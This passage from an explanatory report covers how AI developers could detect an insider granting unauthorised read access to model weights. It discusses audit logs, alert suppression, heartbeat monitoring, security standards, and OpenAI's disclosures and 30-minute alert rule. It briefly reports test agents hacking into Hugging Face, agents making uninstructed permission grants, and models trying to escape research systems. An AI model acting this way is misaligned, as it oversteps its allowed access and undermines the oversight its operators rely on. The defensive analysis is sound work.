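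The security account should hold the locked copy. Its administrators can still change the default retention for future files, so changes to that setting need an alarm. AWS makes an exception to compliance mode when the whole account is closed, which the management account can request for any account in its organisation. AWS normally waits 90 days before deleting a closed account's contents, and the company can ask to reopen the account during that time.

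Locking protects a log file only after CloudTrail has written it. If an administrator stops the logging, the bucket will keep the earlier files but receive no new ones. An organisation-wide trail reduces this risk because administrators of the member accounts can't stop or change it. CloudTrail can also produce signed digests, which contain a fingerprint of each log file, much as Tripwire's baseline does for program files. Investigators can use the digests to check whether anybody has altered or removed a log file.

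AWS separately keeps 90 days of administrative events for each account, and customers can't edit or delete that history. This is a useful minimum for tracing an out-of-band grant, but it doesn't include reads of individual files, so it can't show whether the thirteenth reader copied the weights. Ninety days is also short for an investigation. The FBI searched Sharp's home roughly three months after the theft.

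### Suppressions that expire

A developer has to let administrators silence some alerts, because people ignore alarms that constantly report harmless changes. But it can require a second person to approve each suppression and a program to end it on time. Suppose engineers are moving the weights to a new bucket and expect a week of alerts about the old one. An acceptable request would name the old bucket, the alert rule, the reason and an end date seven days away. A request to mute every storage alert until further notice would cover far more than the move.

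The approver should be someone who understands what will be hidden, such as the owner of the weights. Nobody should be able to suppress the rule that reports new readers. Even during a move, the owner can check a list of twelve approved people and one training service by hand, and the alert is meant to catch an unexpected thirteenth person.

Keeping suppressions in a repository makes them straightforward to approve and review, but code-hosting services commonly let a repository's administrators change or bypass the approval rules. If the platform team's administrator has those rights as well as rights over the cloud, that person can suppress an alert alone, even when the policy requires two people.

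If a scheduled program removes expired suppressions, anyone who can stop that program can extend them all. It is safer for the scanner itself to ignore a suppression after its end date, so that alerts return even if the cleanup program stops. The developer can also send the security team a weekly list of active suppressions and the number of findings each one hid. A rule that has hidden three findings about the weights bucket is worth questioning even if it was properly approved.

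### Raising an alarm when signals stop

When no alert arrives, the recipient doesn't know whether nothing happened or an alert failed to get through. To tell the difference, a developer can send a harmless signal through the system at regular intervals and have an outside monitor raise an alarm if it doesn't arrive.

The signal should pass through every stage. For example, a program could change a test permission on an empty bucket every five minutes. The recorder would store the change, the rule would evaluate it, and the notification service would send the result to the monitor. If the program instead sent a message straight to the notification topic, the signal would keep arriving even after somebody stopped the recorder.

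The monitor needs some patience because log files can be late. Let *H* be the interval between signals, *W* the time allowed for each to arrive, and *k* the number of consecutive signals that must be missing before an alarm. If somebody stops the signals just after one has gone out, the longest delay is

*longest delay = kH + W*

With a signal every five minutes and ten minutes allowed for delivery, one missing signal triggers an alarm within 15 minutes. At 288 signals a day and the rate of late records in Cox's data (fewer than 1 in 3,000), the monitor would raise a false alarm at most about once every ten days. Waiting for two missing signals would make false alarms much rarer, provided that one late file doesn't make the next more likely, but the alarm could then take up to 20 minutes.

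Both delays exceed the 800 seconds that the hypothetical 1-terabyte copy takes. Sending a signal every minute and alerting after two are missed shortens the delay to 12 minutes, most of which is the allowance for late files. A developer that wants more protection can have a program automatically block people from reading the weights when the signals stop, until someone has checked the monitoring. The training service can keep its access so that a broken notification system doesn't halt training.

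If somebody mutes only certain alerts, such as findings about the weights bucket, the regular signals from the empty test bucket will still arrive and won't reveal the suppression. The monitor can check for this by comparing the number of changes to the weights bucket's readers in the locked audit log with the number of alerts it has received about them. If the log contains four changes and the monitor has received three alerts, one alert is missing. Occasional test grants on the weights bucket itself, to an identity that nobody can use, provide another check.

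If the platform team also administers the monitor, the same person may be able to stop both the signal and the alarm about the missing signal. A separate company could run the monitor, but the developer would then need to find out who can edit the contact list, pause the service or cancel the contract. At least two people in different departments should be notified of any such change, for the same reasons that apply to choosing who receives drift alerts.

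### Following control to the provider

Suppose a developer on AWS adopts all of these safeguards. An administrator in the weights account still wants to stop the recording, so it is worth tracing who could allow it:

1. An organisation-wide denial prevents the administrator from stopping the recorder or turning off the service linked to it.
2. A person with full rights in the management account can remove the denial. The developer can divide this power by giving one person the password for the root user and another the security key, but it also has to limit every other administrative identity in the account.
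3. Anyone who can recover the root user's login may be able to get around the division. That could include an email administrator with access to the mailbox that receives password resets.
4. AWS operates the recorder, enforces the denials and the storage lock, and handles account recovery. Its own staff and systems are therefore part of the chain.

Customers can't inspect the last step directly, so they rely on AWS's internal controls, its contracts and outside audits. AWS has strong commercial reasons not to tamper with a customer's logs, but those reasons are not a technical barrier.

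Sending a second copy of the logs to another provider reduces dependence on AWS. AWS couldn't alter that copy, and neither could the developer's AWS administrators if different people control the second account. The copy would still omit any event that AWS failed to record, because the other provider receives only what AWS sends.

The provider may also be the last party able to help. Berulis says in his declaration that if an attacker took over an account at the top of an Azure tenant, only Microsoft could stop the damage. A developer that expects such help needs to arrange it beforehand, because in an emergency a provider will normally take instructions from the account's registered owner and listed contacts, and the insider may be one of them. The developer can register security contacts from outside the platform team and agree with the provider on how it will verify a request when two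 administrators give conflicting orders.

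## What do AI developers disclose and standards require?

An AI developer mostly decides for itself how to look for a thirteenth reader. Security standards, laws and the developers' own published frameworks all deal with unauthorised access to model weights, but few of them set a time within which somebody must notice it. Three questions help in reading these documents:

- Does the document call for a comparison of live permissions with the reviewed policy?
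- Does it name a recipient for the result who is independent of the administrators?
- Does it give a time limit?

### The blanks in SP 800-53

Two sets of requirements for protecting model weights build on SP 800-53, a catalogue of security measures from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Federal agencies must use the catalogue, and private companies can adopt it. Each measure is called a control, and a number in brackets marks an enhancement that adds to it. NIST also publishes low, moderate and high baselines, which are starting sets of controls matched to how much harm a breach of the system would do.

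The closest match to drift detection is enhancement CM-3(5). CSF Tools' *CM-3*, which reproduces the catalogue's fourth revision, says the system must respond automatically "if baseline configurations are changed in an unauthorized manner". A baseline configuration is a system's approved set-up. If a developer includes the readers of the weights bucket in that set-up, adding a thirteenth reader counts as an unauthorised change. NIST's fifth revision uses different wording, but the organisation still chooses the response.

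Two developers could fill in that blank very differently and both truthfully tell an auditor that they had implemented CM-3(5). One might write, "Remove the new reader, and page the owner of the weights and the security team," and the other, "Add a line to the platform team's weekly report."

The enhancement is also optional, even for an organisation that meets the high baseline, since CSF Tools lists no baseline that includes it. The high baseline does include CM-3(1), which requires automated tools to notify approvers of proposed changes and prohibit each change until they approve it. But an administrator who makes an out-of-band grant never proposes it, so approvers get no notice. The prohibition would stop the grant only if the cloud itself enforces it.

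Four other parts of the catalogue bear on the thirteenth reader:

| Control | What the organisation has to do | Who must learn of a problem | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CM-6 (configuration settings) | Document secure settings, approve exceptions and monitor changes | Not specified | None |
| SI-7 (integrity) | Use tools that detect unauthorised changes to chosen software and information | Under SI-7(2), people the organisation chooses | The organisation chooses how often to check |
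| AC-2(4) (automated audit actions) | Automatically log when somebody creates, modifies or removes an account | Not specified in the current revision | None |
| AU-9(4) (management of audit logs) | Let only a chosen subset of privileged users manage logging | Does not apply | Does not apply |

SI-7 describes the kind of check Tripwire makes. A developer could choose the bucket's policy as the information to protect, and a tool would report variant (a), the edit to that policy. It would miss a new policy on the thirteenth person's own account unless the developer had chosen to protect that too.

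AC-2(4) belongs to the moderate and high baselines, according to myctrl.tools' *NIST SP 800-53 Revision 5*. It requires the system to log changes to accounts. An edit to the bucket's policy could fall outside it because the thirteenth person's account stays the same. The fourth revision also required the system to notify people the organisation chose, but the current revision does not.

AU-9(4) comes closest to requiring independence. NIST explains that privileged users who are being audited may obstruct the audit or alter its records. However, the organisation chooses who manages the logs, and the control does not expressly exclude the administrator of the weights bucket.

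### Security levels for model weights

In 2024 the research organisation RAND defined five security levels for model weights, SL1 to SL5, each meant to withstand a more capable attacker than the one before. SL3 is the most relevant to an administrator acting alone, because it covers insiders as well as organised cybercrime.

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out 262 controls adapted from SP 800-53. They address 31 attack methods that RAND considers highly feasible, and they are designed for a developer to introduce in stages within six to 12 months. The high baseline of SP 800-53 has 370 controls, according to myctrl.tools. These totals don't show which framework would help a developer find the thirteenth reader sooner. That depends on how specific the controls on permission changes are and on what the developer writes where a control leaves the choice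 open.

SL5 is a security level meant to withstand attacks by the world's most capable states. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a first draft of the requirements for it in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They work with the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, but according to the draft, this doesn't mean they endorse everything in it.

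The draft covers things a developer has to plan years ahead, such as buildings and specialised chips. Its section on configuration management is less than a page long and contains only an allow-list for software. Thiergart and colleagues say that SL5 also needs most of the controls in existing high-security baselines, which they plan to map in later versions, so the short section doesn't mean that SL5 would permit unreviewed grants. A drift comparison would fit better in those versions because it takes far less time to introduce than a new building.

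Under the draft, the weights stay inside "weight enclaves", isolated groups of machines that run only signed and tested software. The enclaves sit within a larger network with no outside connection. Two people must authorise critical operations on the protected models. If granting read access counts as a critical operation, the administrator could not add the thirteenth reader alone.

The draft also includes a physical limit on how fast data can leave an enclave. Any transfer above the limit has to travel on encrypted physical media, such as a drive carried to another site. Thiergart and colleagues intend the limit to prevent theft of the weights even if other security measures fail. Unlike a software setting, a physical limit can't be raised from a cloud console.

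How much protection this gives depends on the limit and the speed of detection. For illustration, at a limit of 1 megabit per second, copying a 1-terabyte model would take about 93 days, compared with 800 seconds on a fast connection. A daily comparison would run about 93 times before the copy was complete, and any of those runs could find the grant.

The limit would also make some legitimate work much harder, such as training one model across several sites, which requires exchanging large amounts of data between them. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that such training may be infeasible under their rules, and they list the problem among their open questions. They speculate that sites could exchange updates once a day on physical media.

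### California's law and the EU code

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including how they secure unreleased model weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by internal or external parties. The framework should therefore cover threats such as an administrator improperly granting access to those weights, but the developer chooses how to address them.

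SB 53 also requires developers to report a critical safety incident, normally within 15 days of discovering it. Unauthorised access to the weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. This deadline would not apply if the thirteenth reader copied the weights but nobody had yet been killed or injured as a result.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, and signatories can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its security measures include keeping a registry of the devices and locations that store model weights, explicitly authorising each person and program with access, and auditing that access at least every six months.

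The registry would give a defender the list of copies needed to catch variant (d), the copy in another bucket. The audit comes close to comparing live permissions with an approved list, if the auditor checks the permissions in the cloud and not only the approval records. It also has a time limit, but a very long one. If an administrator makes a grant at a random moment, the next six-monthly audit is three months away on average. Even at the illustrative limit of 1 megabit per second, the thirteenth reader could finish copying before the next audit if it was more than 93 days away.

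Short grants are even harder to find through periodic audits. By the formula for scheduled checks, a grant that lasts one day has about a 1 in 183 chance of being in place when a six-monthly audit runs. An auditor who also reads the log of permission changes could find the grant after it has ended.

The Code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights. As in California, the deadline runs from when the developer becomes aware of the incident, so a developer that takes four months to notice the thirteenth reader could still report on time.

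### NIST's newer work on AI

NIST is preparing overlays, which adapt SP 800-53 to a particular kind of system. An older example, *Insider Threat Overlays* (2019), applies to national security systems and comes from ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies. An overlay could set the details that CM-3(5) leaves open, such as who must be alerted to a new reader, for every AI developer that adopts it.

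NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* describes five proposed overlays, including one for AI developers. They may cover components such as model weights and configuration settings. The title uses "super intelligence" because a September 2026 executive order told US agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence". As of October 2026, NIST had published a concept paper and an outline of the overlay for organisations that use and adapt predictive AI, but the developers' overlay was still only a proposal.

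NIST has moved faster on incidents that AI agents cause, publishing ten voluntary practices with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in October 2026. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the practices apply to a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's controls.

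This definition covers only some out-of-band grants. If an agent with cloud rights adds a thirteenth reader without instructions, perhaps to help it finish a task, the grant could be a control incident. It is not one if an administrator tells the agent to add the reader or makes the grant from the console. Comparing live permissions with the reviewed policy would detect the grant equally well in all three cases.

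Several of the practices would still help against a human insider. The agencies recommend giving agents only the access they need, watching for ways to copy weights, and working with independent external auditors. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, operators should also have a policy for shutting agents down when monitoring fails or somebody tampers with it. Blocking people's access to the weights when monitoring signals stop would follow the same principle.

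### What OpenAI publishes about its weights

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that some AI developers have committed to securing their model weights against cybercrime groups and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments.

OpenAI is among those that have published details. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) released in May, serves as its framework under SB 53 and as a public summary of the longer one it keeps under the EU Code. Its list of security measures follows some of the Code's headings closely. Several of the measures could affect the thirteenth reader:

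| Measure OpenAI lists | What it could do | What the result depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-party approval for access to unreleased weights | Stop an administrator from making the grant alone | Whether the cloud enforces the approval |
| Detailed logging | Record the grant and the copying | Who reads the log, and how soon |
| Regular review of access controls | Find a grant that is still in place | How often reviews happen, and whether they examine live permissions |
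| Monitoring for anomalous activity | Flag an unusual download | Whether a new reader's first download counts as unusual |

Multi-party approval is potentially the strongest of these, but its strength depends on where the developer requires it. If the cloud accepts a new grant only after a second person approves it, the administrator can't add a reader alone. If a second person must instead approve each attempt to open the weights, the administrator can add a reader alone, but that reader can't open the weights without approval. If the approval exists only in a request form, the administrator can bypass it by making the grant in the console. OpenAI doesn't specify which arrangement it uses.

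In the framework, OpenAI says that only authorised people can access the interfaces through which staff reach the weights, and that provisioning of this access "may be monitored and logged". The word "may" leaves open whether every new grant would be logged.

The framework mentions regular review but doesn't say how often it happens or whether reviewers compare live permissions with an approved version. For safety incidents, it says OpenAI notifies "appropriate internal teams", which could include the administrator's own.

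OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its main policy for severe risks, gives people outside the engineering teams oversight of security decisions. An internal group recommends safeguards, leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. These people can decide whether the company should compare live permissions with the reviewed policy, but a board committee is poorly suited to respond to urgent alerts.

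In August 2026, OpenAI tightened its security because it couldn't rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had critical hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists "enhanced model weight protections and encryption" among the changes, without further detail. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) added that the company was reducing standing privileges (rights that people or programs hold all the time) and improving how it collects and monitors security logs.

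With fewer standing privileges, fewer people could make an out-of-band grant at any moment. Drift would also be easier to interpret, because if nobody normally has the right to change who can read the bucket, any change should match a recent request for temporary rights.

Anthropic described some of its security measures in May 2025, when it introduced its stricter ASL-3 protections. They included requiring two people to authorise access to the model weights, and early limits on the bandwidth leaving the systems that hold them. Anthropic said the bandwidth limits take advantage of the weights' large size. This is the same reasoning as in the SL5 draft, in a form that developers can apply to existing data centres.

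### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI has published a recipient and a deadline for one kind of alert, but it concerns the behaviour of models. The company introduced the system after July 2026, when agents it was testing hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, it works as follows:

1. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) that the model produces, and pass on anything of concern.
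2. Automated investigators examine the model's actions and reasoning for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards.
3. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system surfaces the activity.
4. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams.
5. If those teams can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

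SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* says staff are "required" to pause. OpenAI's word is "expected", which leaves more room for judgement.

An alert can take 30 minutes to arrive and another 30 to assess, so a pause may not come for an hour. By then, someone on a fast connection could have copied a 1-terabyte model several times. The most serious alerts may arrive much sooner, but OpenAI gives no separate figure for them.

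The system might detect an AI agent granting access, since the investigators look for unauthorised access, among other things. But when an administrator adds a thirteenth reader from the console, the detectors have no model activity to inspect.

OpenAI could still use the same rule for permissions. A new reader who isn't on the approved list would trigger a page to the weights' owner and the security team, who would remove the access unless they could show within a set time that it was legitimate. The rule matters most when nobody is sure, because uncertainty leads to a pause, whereas an ordinary drift alert can stay open for days while the access continues. For the weights, the set time would have to be much shorter than 30 minutes, or the program would have to remove the access first and let people restore it.

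Computing power is unlikely to be an obstacle. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. Comparing thirteen entries with a reviewed list would take a tiny fraction of that, even if a program did it every minute.

In November, OpenAI described further controls on its models in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company says it now monitors frontier models in most settings, including all internal deployments where they use tools, and has teams of its strongest models continuously try to break out of its research systems. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the same post, describes a central "Control Room" that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

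Stopping a model in 35 seconds doesn't revoke anyone's permission to read its weights. To respond as quickly to the thirteenth reader, a developer needs a separate control that blocks access to the bucket, and the person on call needs the authority to use it.

### Staff complaints about security at OpenAI

Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that staff had warned leaders and the board about weak security since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022. They said some came away believing management cared more about keeping pace with competitors than about security. The Indian Express carried the story in November 2026.

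Two of the complaints resemble the causes of permission drift:

- OpenAI kept most of its code in one repository, so anyone who could access the code could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work.
- Employees often modified internal tools, such as the isolated environments for testing models, and nobody consistently checked those changes for security problems. Three people made this claim.

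OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. It said it now regularly reviews the security of its internal tools and keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. It also said the shared repository doesn't contain the model weights.

The sources are anonymous, and several of the practices they describe may have changed. One person told Reuters that in August a senior executive reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to improve its security infrastructure. The complaints also concern code, documents and tools. Neither the complaints nor OpenAI's reply explains who can change the permissions on the weights or who would be told of a change.

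Other incidents in the story show why developers should take insider threats seriously. In October, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer, whom prosecutors accuse of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. In January, a jury convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information about the company's AI technology. In both cases, the target was information other than model weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, although undetected thefts would not be counted.

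An outsider can also act through an employee's account. The security company Hacktron AI said that three of its researchers broke into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts in July and reached some internal systems, including the shared repository. If an attacker took over an administrator's cloud account in a similar way, any permissions the attacker granted would appear to come from the administrator.

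### Why a developer may leave details out

A developer may regularly check who can read its model weights against an approved list without disclosing that it does so. OpenAI calls its list of security measures "non-exhaustive", and its framework is a summary by design. OpenAI may therefore use drift detection without mentioning it there, but outsiders can't count on it doing so or hold the company to it.

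Developers have good reason to keep some details private, because an insider who knows when a check runs, or which permissions it reads, can plan a grant that the check will miss. SB 53 lets a developer redact its published documents to protect its cybersecurity, but the developer must describe and justify the redactions and keep the unredacted versions for five years.

Those reasons apply more to the workings of a particular tool than to the three questions. A developer could state that it compares live access to its weights with a reviewed list, that the result goes to two departments, and that tests have shown a person learns of a new reader within a certain time. It would not have to reveal the names of the buckets, the exact schedule or the grants its tools tend to miss. A thief could learn from a published deadline how fast to work, but would probably hurry anyway. OpenAI evidently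 considered this risk acceptable when it published the 30-minute rule.

Outside assessors can examine controls that the public can't see. OpenAI says it has SOC 2 Type II audits, in which an accounting firm tests whether the controls a company describes worked over a period of months. These audits would cover drift detection only if OpenAI describes it as one of its controls. OpenAI also announced in November that researchers from the security company Cathedral would use OpenAI's models to look for weaknesses in OpenAI's defences. Such testers could also grant access to the weights bucket as a test, and OpenAI could publish how long it took someone to respond.
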